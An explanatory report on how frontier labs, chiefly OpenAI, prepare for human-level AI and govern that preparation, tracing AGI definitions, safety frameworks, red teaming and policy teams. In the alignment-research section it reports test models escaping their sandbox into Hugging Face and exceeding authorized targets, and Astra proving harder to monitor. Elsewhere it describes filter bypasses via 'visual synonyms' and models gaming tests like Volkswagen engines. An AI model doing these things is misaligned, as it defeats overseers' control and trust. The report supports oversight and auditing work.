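# How frontier AI labs prepare for human-level AI, and how far they can govern that preparation themselves

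## What preparing for human-level AI involves and who does it inside a lab

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each employs people to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual or economically valuable work. They test new models for dangerous abilities, study what AI is doing to jobs and security, and advise the executives and directors who decide whether a model goes on sale. They work mostly under self-governance, in which the company sets its own rules and checks and can change them.

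By late 2026, human-level AI was no longer a hypothetical subject. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary work on a computer. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that five days later the company revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Some industry leaders concluded that AGI had arrived, though whether they were right depends heavily on how AGI is defined.

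### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test of whether machines do most paid work better than people, regardless of how they do it. The definition doesn't specify, for example, whether physical labour counts or how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need.

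*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a person rather than using an economic measure. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. The tests are adapted from those psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

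The two definitions can classify the same system in opposite ways. A model that does most office work better than the staff but retains nothing from one day to the next can still meet the Charter's test if the work gets done anyway. The same model cannot score above 90% on the other scale. A system could also score 100% without being able to do any particular job. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, so a zero in memory lowers the score as much as a zero in mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definition, notes that the psychological definition also leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough.

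Even so, at the Astra briefing in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). This was his personal view, and OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

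Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, criticizes Huang for never defining the term and Marcus for shifting from the 2025 definition to a harder list of requirements. The complaint about Huang is stronger, because nobody can check his claim without a definition. The scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues do not settle whether AGI has arrived, because they cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5, both much weaker than Astra.

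### Who can declare that AGI has arrived

Anyone can declare that AGI has been reached, and since April 2026 a declaration appears to have had no commercial consequences for OpenAI. Earlier, it could have had very large ones. Microsoft began licensing OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology in 2019, and the licence would not cover AGI itself. Goldman (2024) quoted OpenAI's description of its structure: "the board determines when we've attained AGI". In principle, then, a board vote could have cut off OpenAI's main commercial partner from its best technology.

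A contract needs a firmer definition of AGI than the Charter's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a press report that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could check that figure, but it measures neither human ability nor most economically valuable work.

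In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a new arrangement. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Several terms hung on the result:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
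- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would remain the exclusive home of OpenAI's programming interface until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to the models ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so they no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached. Giving the panel the final decision was an improvement on leaving it to OpenAI's board, because OpenAI had money at stake.

The arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition and process had not changed. On April 27 Microsoft (2026) announced amended terms under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft did not mention the panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both read the new terms as the end of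 the AGI clause, and Brockman confirmed this in September. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks from *The New Stack* in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

One of OpenAI's promises still depends on the term "AGI". In its Charter, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The Charter names no outside body to judge when that point has come.

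### Two kinds of readiness

A lab cannot sensibly wait until AGI arrives to prepare for it, because there is no agreed test for AGI and nobody to rule on whether it has arrived. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage therefore used "ready for AGI" to mean able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He judged in 2024 that neither the labs nor the world was ready.

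People often confuse a company's readiness with society's. A company is ready if its staff know what a new model can do, they can protect it from theft, and someone has the authority to hold it back. Society's readiness depends on hospitals, employers, courts and governments, so a lab could do everything right and still leave society unprepared. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, writes in *Our principles* that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". His example is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. One company's filters don't restrict a rival's model, so society also needs medical defences that work against pathogens nobody has seen before.

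A lab's study of AI and employment may help a labour ministry, but it is not evidence that the lab can control its next model. A lab's readiness and a country's readiness overlap in one area, regulation, because a government that can inspect a lab and enforce rules on it makes both the lab and the country better prepared.

### The division of labour

Labs divide work between teams differently, but the same jobs recur. Policy researchers study how AI affects society and how companies and governments should act. They produce papers, internal advice and sometimes new procedures. At OpenAI, Brundage and colleagues started the external red teaming programme, in which outsiders attack models to find flaws. They also led the work on the first several system cards, which report a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

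The public policy team, which some companies call government affairs or global affairs, represents the company to lawmakers and officials. It meets with them, testifies, and takes positions on bills. Its lobbyists argue for the rules the company wants, while a policy researcher can ask which rules would be best for the public. In a September 2026 post quoted by Curi and colleagues, the New York Assembly member Alex Bores complained of a "long history" of technology companies saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores gave no example in that remark, but it is a fair warning against treating a lab's research papers as a guide to what it asks for in a legislature.

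Other staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Their results go to the people who decide whether to release the model, and some appear in the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers these tests from page 71, after long chapters on the model's behaviour and on how well humans can monitor it. The card also includes evaluations by third-party assessors, which are organisations outside the company that test its models or inspect its practices. For Astra, these were the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI.

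Alignment researchers try to get a model to do what its developers and users intend, and to notice when it does not. Their tests measure what a model tends to do when it has the chance, rather than what it is capable of doing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the target in 48% of cases, and that Astra did so in none.

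That is a large improvement on a test the company designed itself. However, Fried reported that Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote three days after the launch that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Security staff protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Security staff also help build sandboxes, the sealed environments in which colleagues run risky tests. The Hugging Face breach showed that they have to guard against threats from inside the lab as well as outside thieves.

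The board of directors sits above all these teams and can overrule executives. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a duty to a stated public purpose, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's structure, considers the most important to be the requirement that directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. But directors know a model mostly through what staff tell them, so their ability to stop it in practice depends on the quality of those reports.

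### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy linking dangerous model abilities to safeguards it promises to have in place. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Suppose a lab decides that if a model working alone can break into a replica of a hospital's network in more than one attempt out of ten, it will not release the model until a filter blocks such requests and hired attackers have tried for two weeks to get past the filter and failed. The one-in-ten mark is the capability threshold, the filter is the safeguard, and the two weeks of failed attacks are the evidence that it works. Before each release, the testing team runs the break-in attempts. If the model exceeds the mark, engineers build the filter and senior managers decide whether it is good enough. Because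 the lab controls every step, it can set the mark high, test with less effort than a real criminal would make, accept a weak filter, or rewrite the rule. The rule can still change what a company does. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and Fried reported that the company slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

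### Why so much rests with the companies

A lab's staff are the first to see what a new model can do, and they may use it for some time before anyone outside knows it exists. This use inside the company is called internal deployment. In 2024, Brundage thought the gap between what labs had and what the public could use was not large. OpenAI's disclosure of September 2026 suggests the gap is at least sometimes wider, because the unreleased model had already solved a famous mathematics problem when the public learned of it.

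Outsiders also lack information about how the labs work. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from a research centre on AI governance, lists what governments should make companies report, including how far AI has taken over AI research, how fast the models are improving, how a company divides its research spending, and whether AI systems contribute to high-stakes research decisions. Some of this is public because a company chose to publish it, such as Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August with only high-level supervision. But the company can also choose to stop publishing, or to publish only the figures that suit it.

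Governments had little power to step in before Astra's release. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. But that review is voluntary, and, as Constantin pointed out, under its framework it expressly does not count as advance clearance. In the European Union, the Commission can use its own powers to evaluate a model only once the model is on the market. OpenAI, which stood to profit from Astra, therefore decided whether to train it, use it internally and release it.

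Some of the people who hold this power want to share it. Pachocki, for example, co-wrote the GovAI paper, which recommends that governments place auditors inside frontier companies and gain the means to shut down dangerous research experiments.

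## OpenAI's Policy Research and AGI Readiness teams, 2018 to 2024

Miles Brundage joined OpenAI in 2018 as a research scientist on its Policy team. He had earlier earned a doctorate at Arizona State University, held a research post at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy. He later became Head of Policy Research and then Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, leading the teams of those names, and left in October 2024. Much of the teams' work is public, and both Brundage and a colleague, Rosie Campbell, explained why they left, so this case gives an unusually full picture of what policy researchers do in a lab.

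Brundage's remit changed along with his title. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes a job that narrowed over the years from safety testing methods and current questions of national and international governance to the handling of a possible superhuman AGI. Meanwhile, OpenAI hired senior people with political experience. Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, oversaw its early outreach to governments, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative, became vice president of global affairs. Meyer speculates that losing parts of his job to later arrivals may have finally led Brundage to leave, but Brundage did not mention this in his own account. He also described his last job more broadly than Meyer does, as work on how ready both OpenAI and the wider world were for increasingly capable AI.

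### Red teaming

External red teaming was the part of the work most able to change a decision. In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, a system that turns written descriptions into pictures. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. About 400 people got access at first, none for commercial use. By contrast, OpenAI had let vetted companies build commercial products with GPT-3, an earlier text generator, while scholars were still testing it for bias.

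It is hard to tell how much of this change came from the testers. Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on the policy team, had told the same reporter a year earlier that OpenAI should perhaps stop doing both at once, so the company may already have been leaning toward a slower release. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a clearer case. Testers of the DALL-E systems found they could get past the filter on sexually explicit images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before deploying the system.

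OpenAI's staff run a red-teaming campaign in four steps:

- They decide which risks to test for and which experts to recruit.
- They choose the version of the model that the testers will get. An early version without safeguards gives an idea of the underlying risk, while a nearly finished one lets testers look for gaps in the safeguards.
- They provide an interface, instructions and a format for writing up findings.
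- They sort the findings, decide which ones break an existing policy, and turn some of them into automated tests.

The last step makes the expert testers' work reusable. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts like the ones the testers had written, and then to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. The company could repeat that test without recruiting the experts again.

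In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes work with more than 50 of them, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. Without safeguards, the model could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models had, and OpenAI trained the released version to refuse direct requests for such guidance. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards were brittle in some cases, and that its choice of testers favoured people with academic or industry backgrounds and ties to Western, English-speaking countries.

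These testers could influence OpenAI but had no authority over it. OpenAI chose them, chose what they could see and decided what to do with their findings. The acknowledgements in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* state that taking part "is not an endorsement of the deployment plans of OpenAI". OpenAI told members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts on call, that they might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Ahmad and colleagues, who wrote as OpenAI staff, conclude that red teaming needs accountability for the risks it uncovers and "externally specified thresholds", meaning that someone outside the company should set the level of risk at which the company has to act. Their paper came out in November 2024, a month after Brundage left.

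### System cards

A system card mostly informs people about a decision the company has already made. The report OpenAI published with DALL-E 2, which Brundage wrote with four colleagues, is an early example. It included pictures showing that the system reproduced gender and racial stereotypes when asked for a lawyer or a flight attendant, for example. The researchers also tried removing sexual content from the training data, partly to protect women, but the system then produced fewer pictures of women in general. Brundage told Vox that nobody in the industry had a foolproof answer to bias, and that much of the work was "just being transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations".

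In the same published document, the team warned that even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology, but OpenAI went ahead with the preview. Brundage said that some OpenAI researchers were excited to release the system because they saw others catching up.

Policy researchers produced much of GPT-4's system card, according to its credits. Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger led the card, Lama Ahmad led the expert testing, and Pamela Mishkin led the evaluations of economic impact and of overreliance, meaning users trusting the model more than they should. Brundage worked on overreliance and on the analysis of broader impacts. A card can affect a launch indirectly, because staff must run tests before they can report the results, and they may find it easier to fix an embarrassing problem than to publish it. But OpenAI decided what went into the card, and the procedure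 did not require it to delay a model because of the card's contents.

### Research on regulation and computing power

The teams' published research could only inform decisions, and most of those decisions belonged to governments. In a paper on computing power, Brundage and his co-authors argued that computing hardware is a good place to apply rules because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. A government can find a large data centre, stop a buyer from getting chips, and count the chips a buyer has, none of which is easy with software or data because people can copy them. Governments need staff for this work. When he left OpenAI, Brundage called on Congress to fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that oversees chip exports, so that the government would have some idea where advanced chips go after export.

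The research on regulation started from a problem of incentives. A company that releases an unsafe model keeps the revenue, while other people bear much of the harm. Companies also cannot check how safe their competitors are, so each may assume that the others are cutting corners, or will later, and do the same to keep up. Commercial pressure encourages some kinds of safety, because customers dislike products that fail in obvious ways, but Brundage thought it irresponsible to rely on that pressure for risks that are new, hard to trace, or unlikely but very severe. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper of which he was lead author, proposed third-party audits as one way for companies to prove their safety claims.

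OpenAI was not obliged to follow its own researchers when it lobbied. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, a newsletter article about Brundage's departure, notes that the company had long voiced support for regulation but formally opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have been the first major binding AI safety law in the United States. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. However, opposing a particular bill can be consistent with supporting regulation in general.

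### Levels of AI and private advice

In July 2024, reports appeared of a scale that OpenAI had shown its staff for measuring progress toward AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared it with the scales used for self-driving cars, and noted that researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed a five-level scale of their own. The Decoder listed OpenAI's levels:

- Level 1: chatbots that use natural language.
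- Level 2: reasoners that solve problems at a human level.
- Level 3: agents that can take actions.
- Level 4: innovators that can make new inventions.
- Level 5: systems that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Managers reportedly told staff that OpenAI was close to the second level. The AGI Readiness team was developing this framework further when Brundage left, and he hoped to publish a paper on it. He thought "AGI" was an overloaded term that made people think of a single line to cross, when in practice a company needs to prepare in stages. A scale like this could help staff and officials agree on how advanced the technology is. But it could be used to restrict a model only if someone attached a rule to one of the levels, and the levels describe useful work more than danger. A reasoner at level 2 might seriously help someone make a weapon long before any system could run an organisation.

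Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board, who had the power to stop a project. He said he had told them what he thought OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He did not publish the advice, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI followed it. An adviser in that position can persuade decision-makers but has no vote or veto.

The preparations for GPT-4 include a rare public example of internal advice. OpenAI was concerned that the launch might accelerate competition between labs and lower safety standards, and it asked forecasters how different launch plans would affect these risks. They predicted that delaying the release by a further six months would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, partly because of the same concern, and released the model in March 2023 without the further delay. The forecast informed the decision, but the company was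 free to weigh it against its other goals for the launch.

### Why Brundage left

Brundage gave three connected reasons for leaving and did not rank them. One was that he could no longer publish on all the subjects he cared about. OpenAI reviewed its researchers' work before publication, and by 2024 the company was so prominent that people examined everything it published from many angles. Brundage had helped write several versions of the publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable in industry, but OpenAI's limits had "become too much" for him. He also lacked time to work on several topics he thought important.

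Press accounts put this more strongly. Meyer writes of increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say, and Obsolete concludes that OpenAI was policing his publications too harshly. Brundage did not go that far, and his post gives no example of a paper that the company blocked or changed. Both articles recall that Altman had objected to a paper co-written by Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, because it criticized the company. That is evidence that public criticism could cause conflict among OpenAI's leaders, but it is weaker evidence about the review process for staff, since Toner was a board member. Even so, review matters to anyone who relies on a lab's policy papers, because they see only what the company approved and cannot tell what it left out.

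His second reason was bias. He had tried to be impartial, but thought that working every day with people at a company was bound to affect his judgement of it. Working there also affected how others heard him. He believed policymakers needed to act more urgently, and listeners often dismiss this as hype when it comes from people in industry. He would lose access to some information about the newest systems by leaving, but he judged that enough was public to make the case without it.

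Finally, Brundage felt that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had given his advice on OpenAI's own readiness and expected to be more effective on the world's readiness from outside, including on the regulation of OpenAI. Obsolete quotes a sceptical reader who took this to mean that the executives were not listening. That may be right, but his words are also consistent with the executives having listened and his having little to add. His mild tone does not settle the question, since Altman was among the people who commented on drafts of the post. Obsolete also suggests that someone worried about safety at OpenAI might hold back criticism to avoid discouraging other careful people from working there.

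In a friendly public reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that independent research would give Brundage "the opportunity to have an impact on a wider scale", and that the company was excited to learn from his work. OpenAI also offered his next project funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review the results before publication. The remarks Fortune reported did not address Brundage's judgement that the company was unready.

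### The judgement on readiness

Brundage concluded that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He said that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready at the relevant time was a separate question. A lab can be unprepared for a future system and still be making good progress toward handling it.

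He did not answer the second question. He wrote that the answer would depend on how the culture of safety and security developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how difficult safety turned out to be. He considered recent additions to OpenAI's board a step in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

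Quoted without its qualification, Brundage's 2024 judgement that OpenAI was unready sounds like a prediction of failure. The qualification offers little reassurance, though, because whether being unready in 2024 was acceptable depends on how much time was left, and OpenAI's president was talking about an "AGI era" less than two years later. Brundage's judgement carries weight because he had spent years inside the company and briefed its board. But he published no list of the gaps and no test for when a lab would be ready, so his judgement cannot be used to measure whether OpenAI has improved since.

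In his farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete reproduces in full, he was more specific about what had to improve. He asked for rigorous decisions about development and deployment, especially internal deployment, which he said would become increasingly important. He also urged staff to raise concerns, arguing that people nearly always overestimate the consequences of doing so. Some of his colleagues had reason to be cautious, because it had emerged earlier that year that OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company to keep equity they had already earned.

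### Policy research inside and outside a lab

Brundage thought some kinds of policy research were better done outside the labs, though he did not conclude that labs should stop doing policy research. He thought outside work was preferable more often for policy research than for safety and security. Independence matters most where the conclusion affects the company's income. For example, a study of whether labs need stricter regulation is more believable if no lab pays its author, who can also publish it without a company's approval.

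But Brundage also wanted some people inside OpenAI "pushing for good policy stances". Regulation determined few of the decisions at a frontier lab, so they depended on the people who worked there and what they were willing to argue for. For this reason, he told people considering a job at OpenAI that in most cases they should take it. The red teaming of DALL-E 2 supports his view that insiders matter. Outsiders suggested the limited release, but they could do so only because OpenAI had let them test the system months before the public heard of it. Someone inside had to arrange that access, understand the findings and take them to the people planning the launch.

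### What happened to the team

OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The Economic Research group, which had recently been part of the team, moved under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, with Mishkin still leading it. OpenAI distributed the remaining staff among other teams, and Brundage worked with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to the new Mission Alignment team. Neither Brundage nor OpenAI published a list of which projects outside economic research continued and who took them over.

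Campbell's experience suggests that some of the work could not continue at OpenAI. She had joined in 2021 to help set up safety policies for the company's programming interface, and later worked with Brundage on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and whether AI systems might have feelings. In her departure message to colleagues in late 2024, she thanked OpenAI for supporting this "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", but wrote that she could see no place to continue it there. She was unsettled by changes at the company over the previous year and by the loss of people who had shaped its culture. She asked those who stayed to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

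She repeated the main points in court in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she told the jury that the Readiness team had studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and was particularly worried about a few companies gaining control of most AI capability. OpenAI offered team members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She said it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work". On cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products need large amounts of computing power, but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

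Campbell was a witness for one side in a bitter dispute, but she had made the same complaint about the lack of a place for her work in her 2024 message, well before the trial. She was concerned that the directors who joined the board after Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced, while Brundage welcomed recent additions. They may have had different directors in mind.

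The dispersal followed many other departures, including those of the leaders of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had disbanded in May 2024. Obsolete looked at four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there. People in technology change jobs often, so the count is weak evidence of why they left, but it suggests that OpenAI had few people left who remembered how it had made its earlier decisions about safety.

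### Brundage's arguments since 2024

That history was disputed in March 2025, after OpenAI published a new account of its approach to safety. The account covered its handling of GPT-2, a text generator whose full version it had held back for months in 2019 because of concerns about misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage accused the company of "rewriting history". He argued that the new account favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage had co-written a paper on GPT-2's policy implications, so he was also defending his own work. But the disagreement matters in practice, because a company that needs proof of danger before it will wait has little reason to act on advice like the DALL-E 2 testers', which was based on what might go wrong with a wide release.

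Brundage's main project since leaving has been to get outsiders to check what labs say about safety. In 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that launched publicly in January 2026. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he said he had learned at OpenAI that nobody forces labs to work with outside experts and that labs "kind of write their own rules". AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay for 14 staff and two years of work.

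In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage proposes audits in which outsiders would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with agreed standards. Auditors would need secure access to information the company does not publish. This goes well beyond red teaming, where the company usually shows testers a model and little else. A paper by Brundage and more than 30 co-authors sets out four levels of assurance. Level 1 involves limited access and resembles the outside testing that labs already pay for. Level 4 would be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty.

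In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the case for auditing whole organisations instead of individual models. They also discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only when software detected an emissions test. An auditor who sees only a model's test results has the same difficulty, because the company may have prepared for the test. Examining how the company trains, stores and internally uses its models makes this kind of deception harder.

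AVERI does not want to become a large auditing firm, though it plans some pilot audits. Brundage expects existing accounting and testing companies, or new ones, to do most of the work. He hopes that business customers, insurers and investors will demand audits even if no law requires them. An insurer, for example, could refuse to cover a company that depends on an AI model until an independent auditor has checked the model's developer. This approach does not need to wait for Congress, but it could create a market for easy approval, and Brundage recognizes the danger of auditors producing many poor audits to meet deadlines and make money. He has proposed a body to supervise them, modelled on the one the United States set up for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. He thinks that requiring government approval before each release will rarely if ever suit AI.

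Auditors will also need scarce skills, and the labs can pay people who have them far more than an auditor can. Brundage suggests mixed teams drawn from audit firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities.

AVERI also has to manage its own independence. No single donor provides most of its money, and none of its named funders is a frontier lab. They do include an AI insurance company with a commercial interest in auditing, and current and former lab employees below executive level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have offered it credits for using their models. In 2024, Brundage said that accepting this kind of help from OpenAI might compromise his independence, or at least appear to. An institute that studies how to audit these models can hardly avoid using them, so AVERI will probably have to keep accepting some cooperation from the companies it wants others to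 inspect.

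## OpenAI's later policy teams, from Mission Alignment to Strategic Futures

When OpenAI broke up the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, it already had a new team, Mission Alignment, to take on some of the work. Sam Altman had announced on September 25 that Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher, would lead it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* notes that Mira Murati, the chief technical officer, and two key researchers announced their departures the same day. According to Fortune, Murati had often settled arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team.

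### Mission Alignment

Platformer describes the Mission Alignment team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained the mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and was supposed to keep the company's internal operations consistent with the mission. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

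Explaining a mission is communications work, checking a company's conduct against it is closer to internal auditing, and making models safe is technical research. A team of seven could not have done much work on all three.

There is little public evidence of what the team produced. It inherited some projects from AGI Readiness, but it is not known for anything comparable to the earlier group's system cards and papers. Such a team can be useful without publishing, for example if a manager drops a bad plan after talking to it, but outsiders cannot distinguish this from a team with no influence.

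OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its staff to other teams. The company called this a routine reorganization, according to Data Phoenix. Mission Alignment was at least the third such team OpenAI had closed in under two years, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

### The chief futurist

Achiam then became OpenAI's chief futurist, with one colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet, who had worked in the US national laboratories and the intelligence community. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, Achiam described the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI. He planned to study how AI might interact unexpectedly with world events and other sciences. He also planned to study test-time compute, which means letting a model work longer on a question to get a better answer. If more computing power produces better answers, a rich country or company can get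 more out of the same model than its rivals can.

The post produced at least one substantial paper, on international security, which Achiam and Pruet wrote with Anna Makanju and Jonathan Reiber. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, summarized it in the newsletter that announced Achiam's appointment. Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. According to the paper, this uncertainty is itself a danger because it makes governments more likely to miscalculate. Baker also warned of a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what institutions use it for. If armed forces close that gap quickly, the balance between countries could shift faster than planners expect.

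Baker concluded that governments should not wait for certainty before adapting. That may be good advice, but it also suits a company that sells AI to governments.

The Chinese journalist 徐 (Xu, 2026) reported in *OpenAI权力洗牌* that industry analysts saw the futurist job as a promotion in name only, an advisory post in which Achiam no longer had a veto. Xu gives no evidence that Achiam had a veto before. The post was advisory, but so was most of the policy work before it.

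Achiam left in July 2026, after nearly nine years. He told staff that no single incident had prompted the decision and that he would keep working on safe AI outside the major labs, according to a summary of WIRED's reporting in AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). OpenAI did not say whether anyone would replace him.

He had a reputation for raising safety concerns with powerful people. According to Xu, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that he asked Musk in 2018 whether building AGI at Tesla would come at the expense of safety, and that Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues later gave him a golden donkey trophy to encourage him to keep raising such concerns.

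Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists other departures around the same time, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. Sandhini Agarwal, who had co-led GPT-4's system card, also left in July. OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Strategic Futures

On July 6, the same month Achiam left, Dean Ball joined OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Ball had advised the White House on AI and was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). He was also known for criticizing the AI industry and the government in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

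He announced the job there in *That Untravell'd World*. The team reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and has four subjects:

- catastrophic risk;
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work;
- the effects of AI on work;
- relations between labs, governments and society.

The team works on public proposals, such as ideas for legislation, and on OpenAI's internal governance. Ball said internal governance was his main reason for joining. He had come to think that the labs would shape, and perhaps make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and that he needed to see a lab from inside to develop this idea further.

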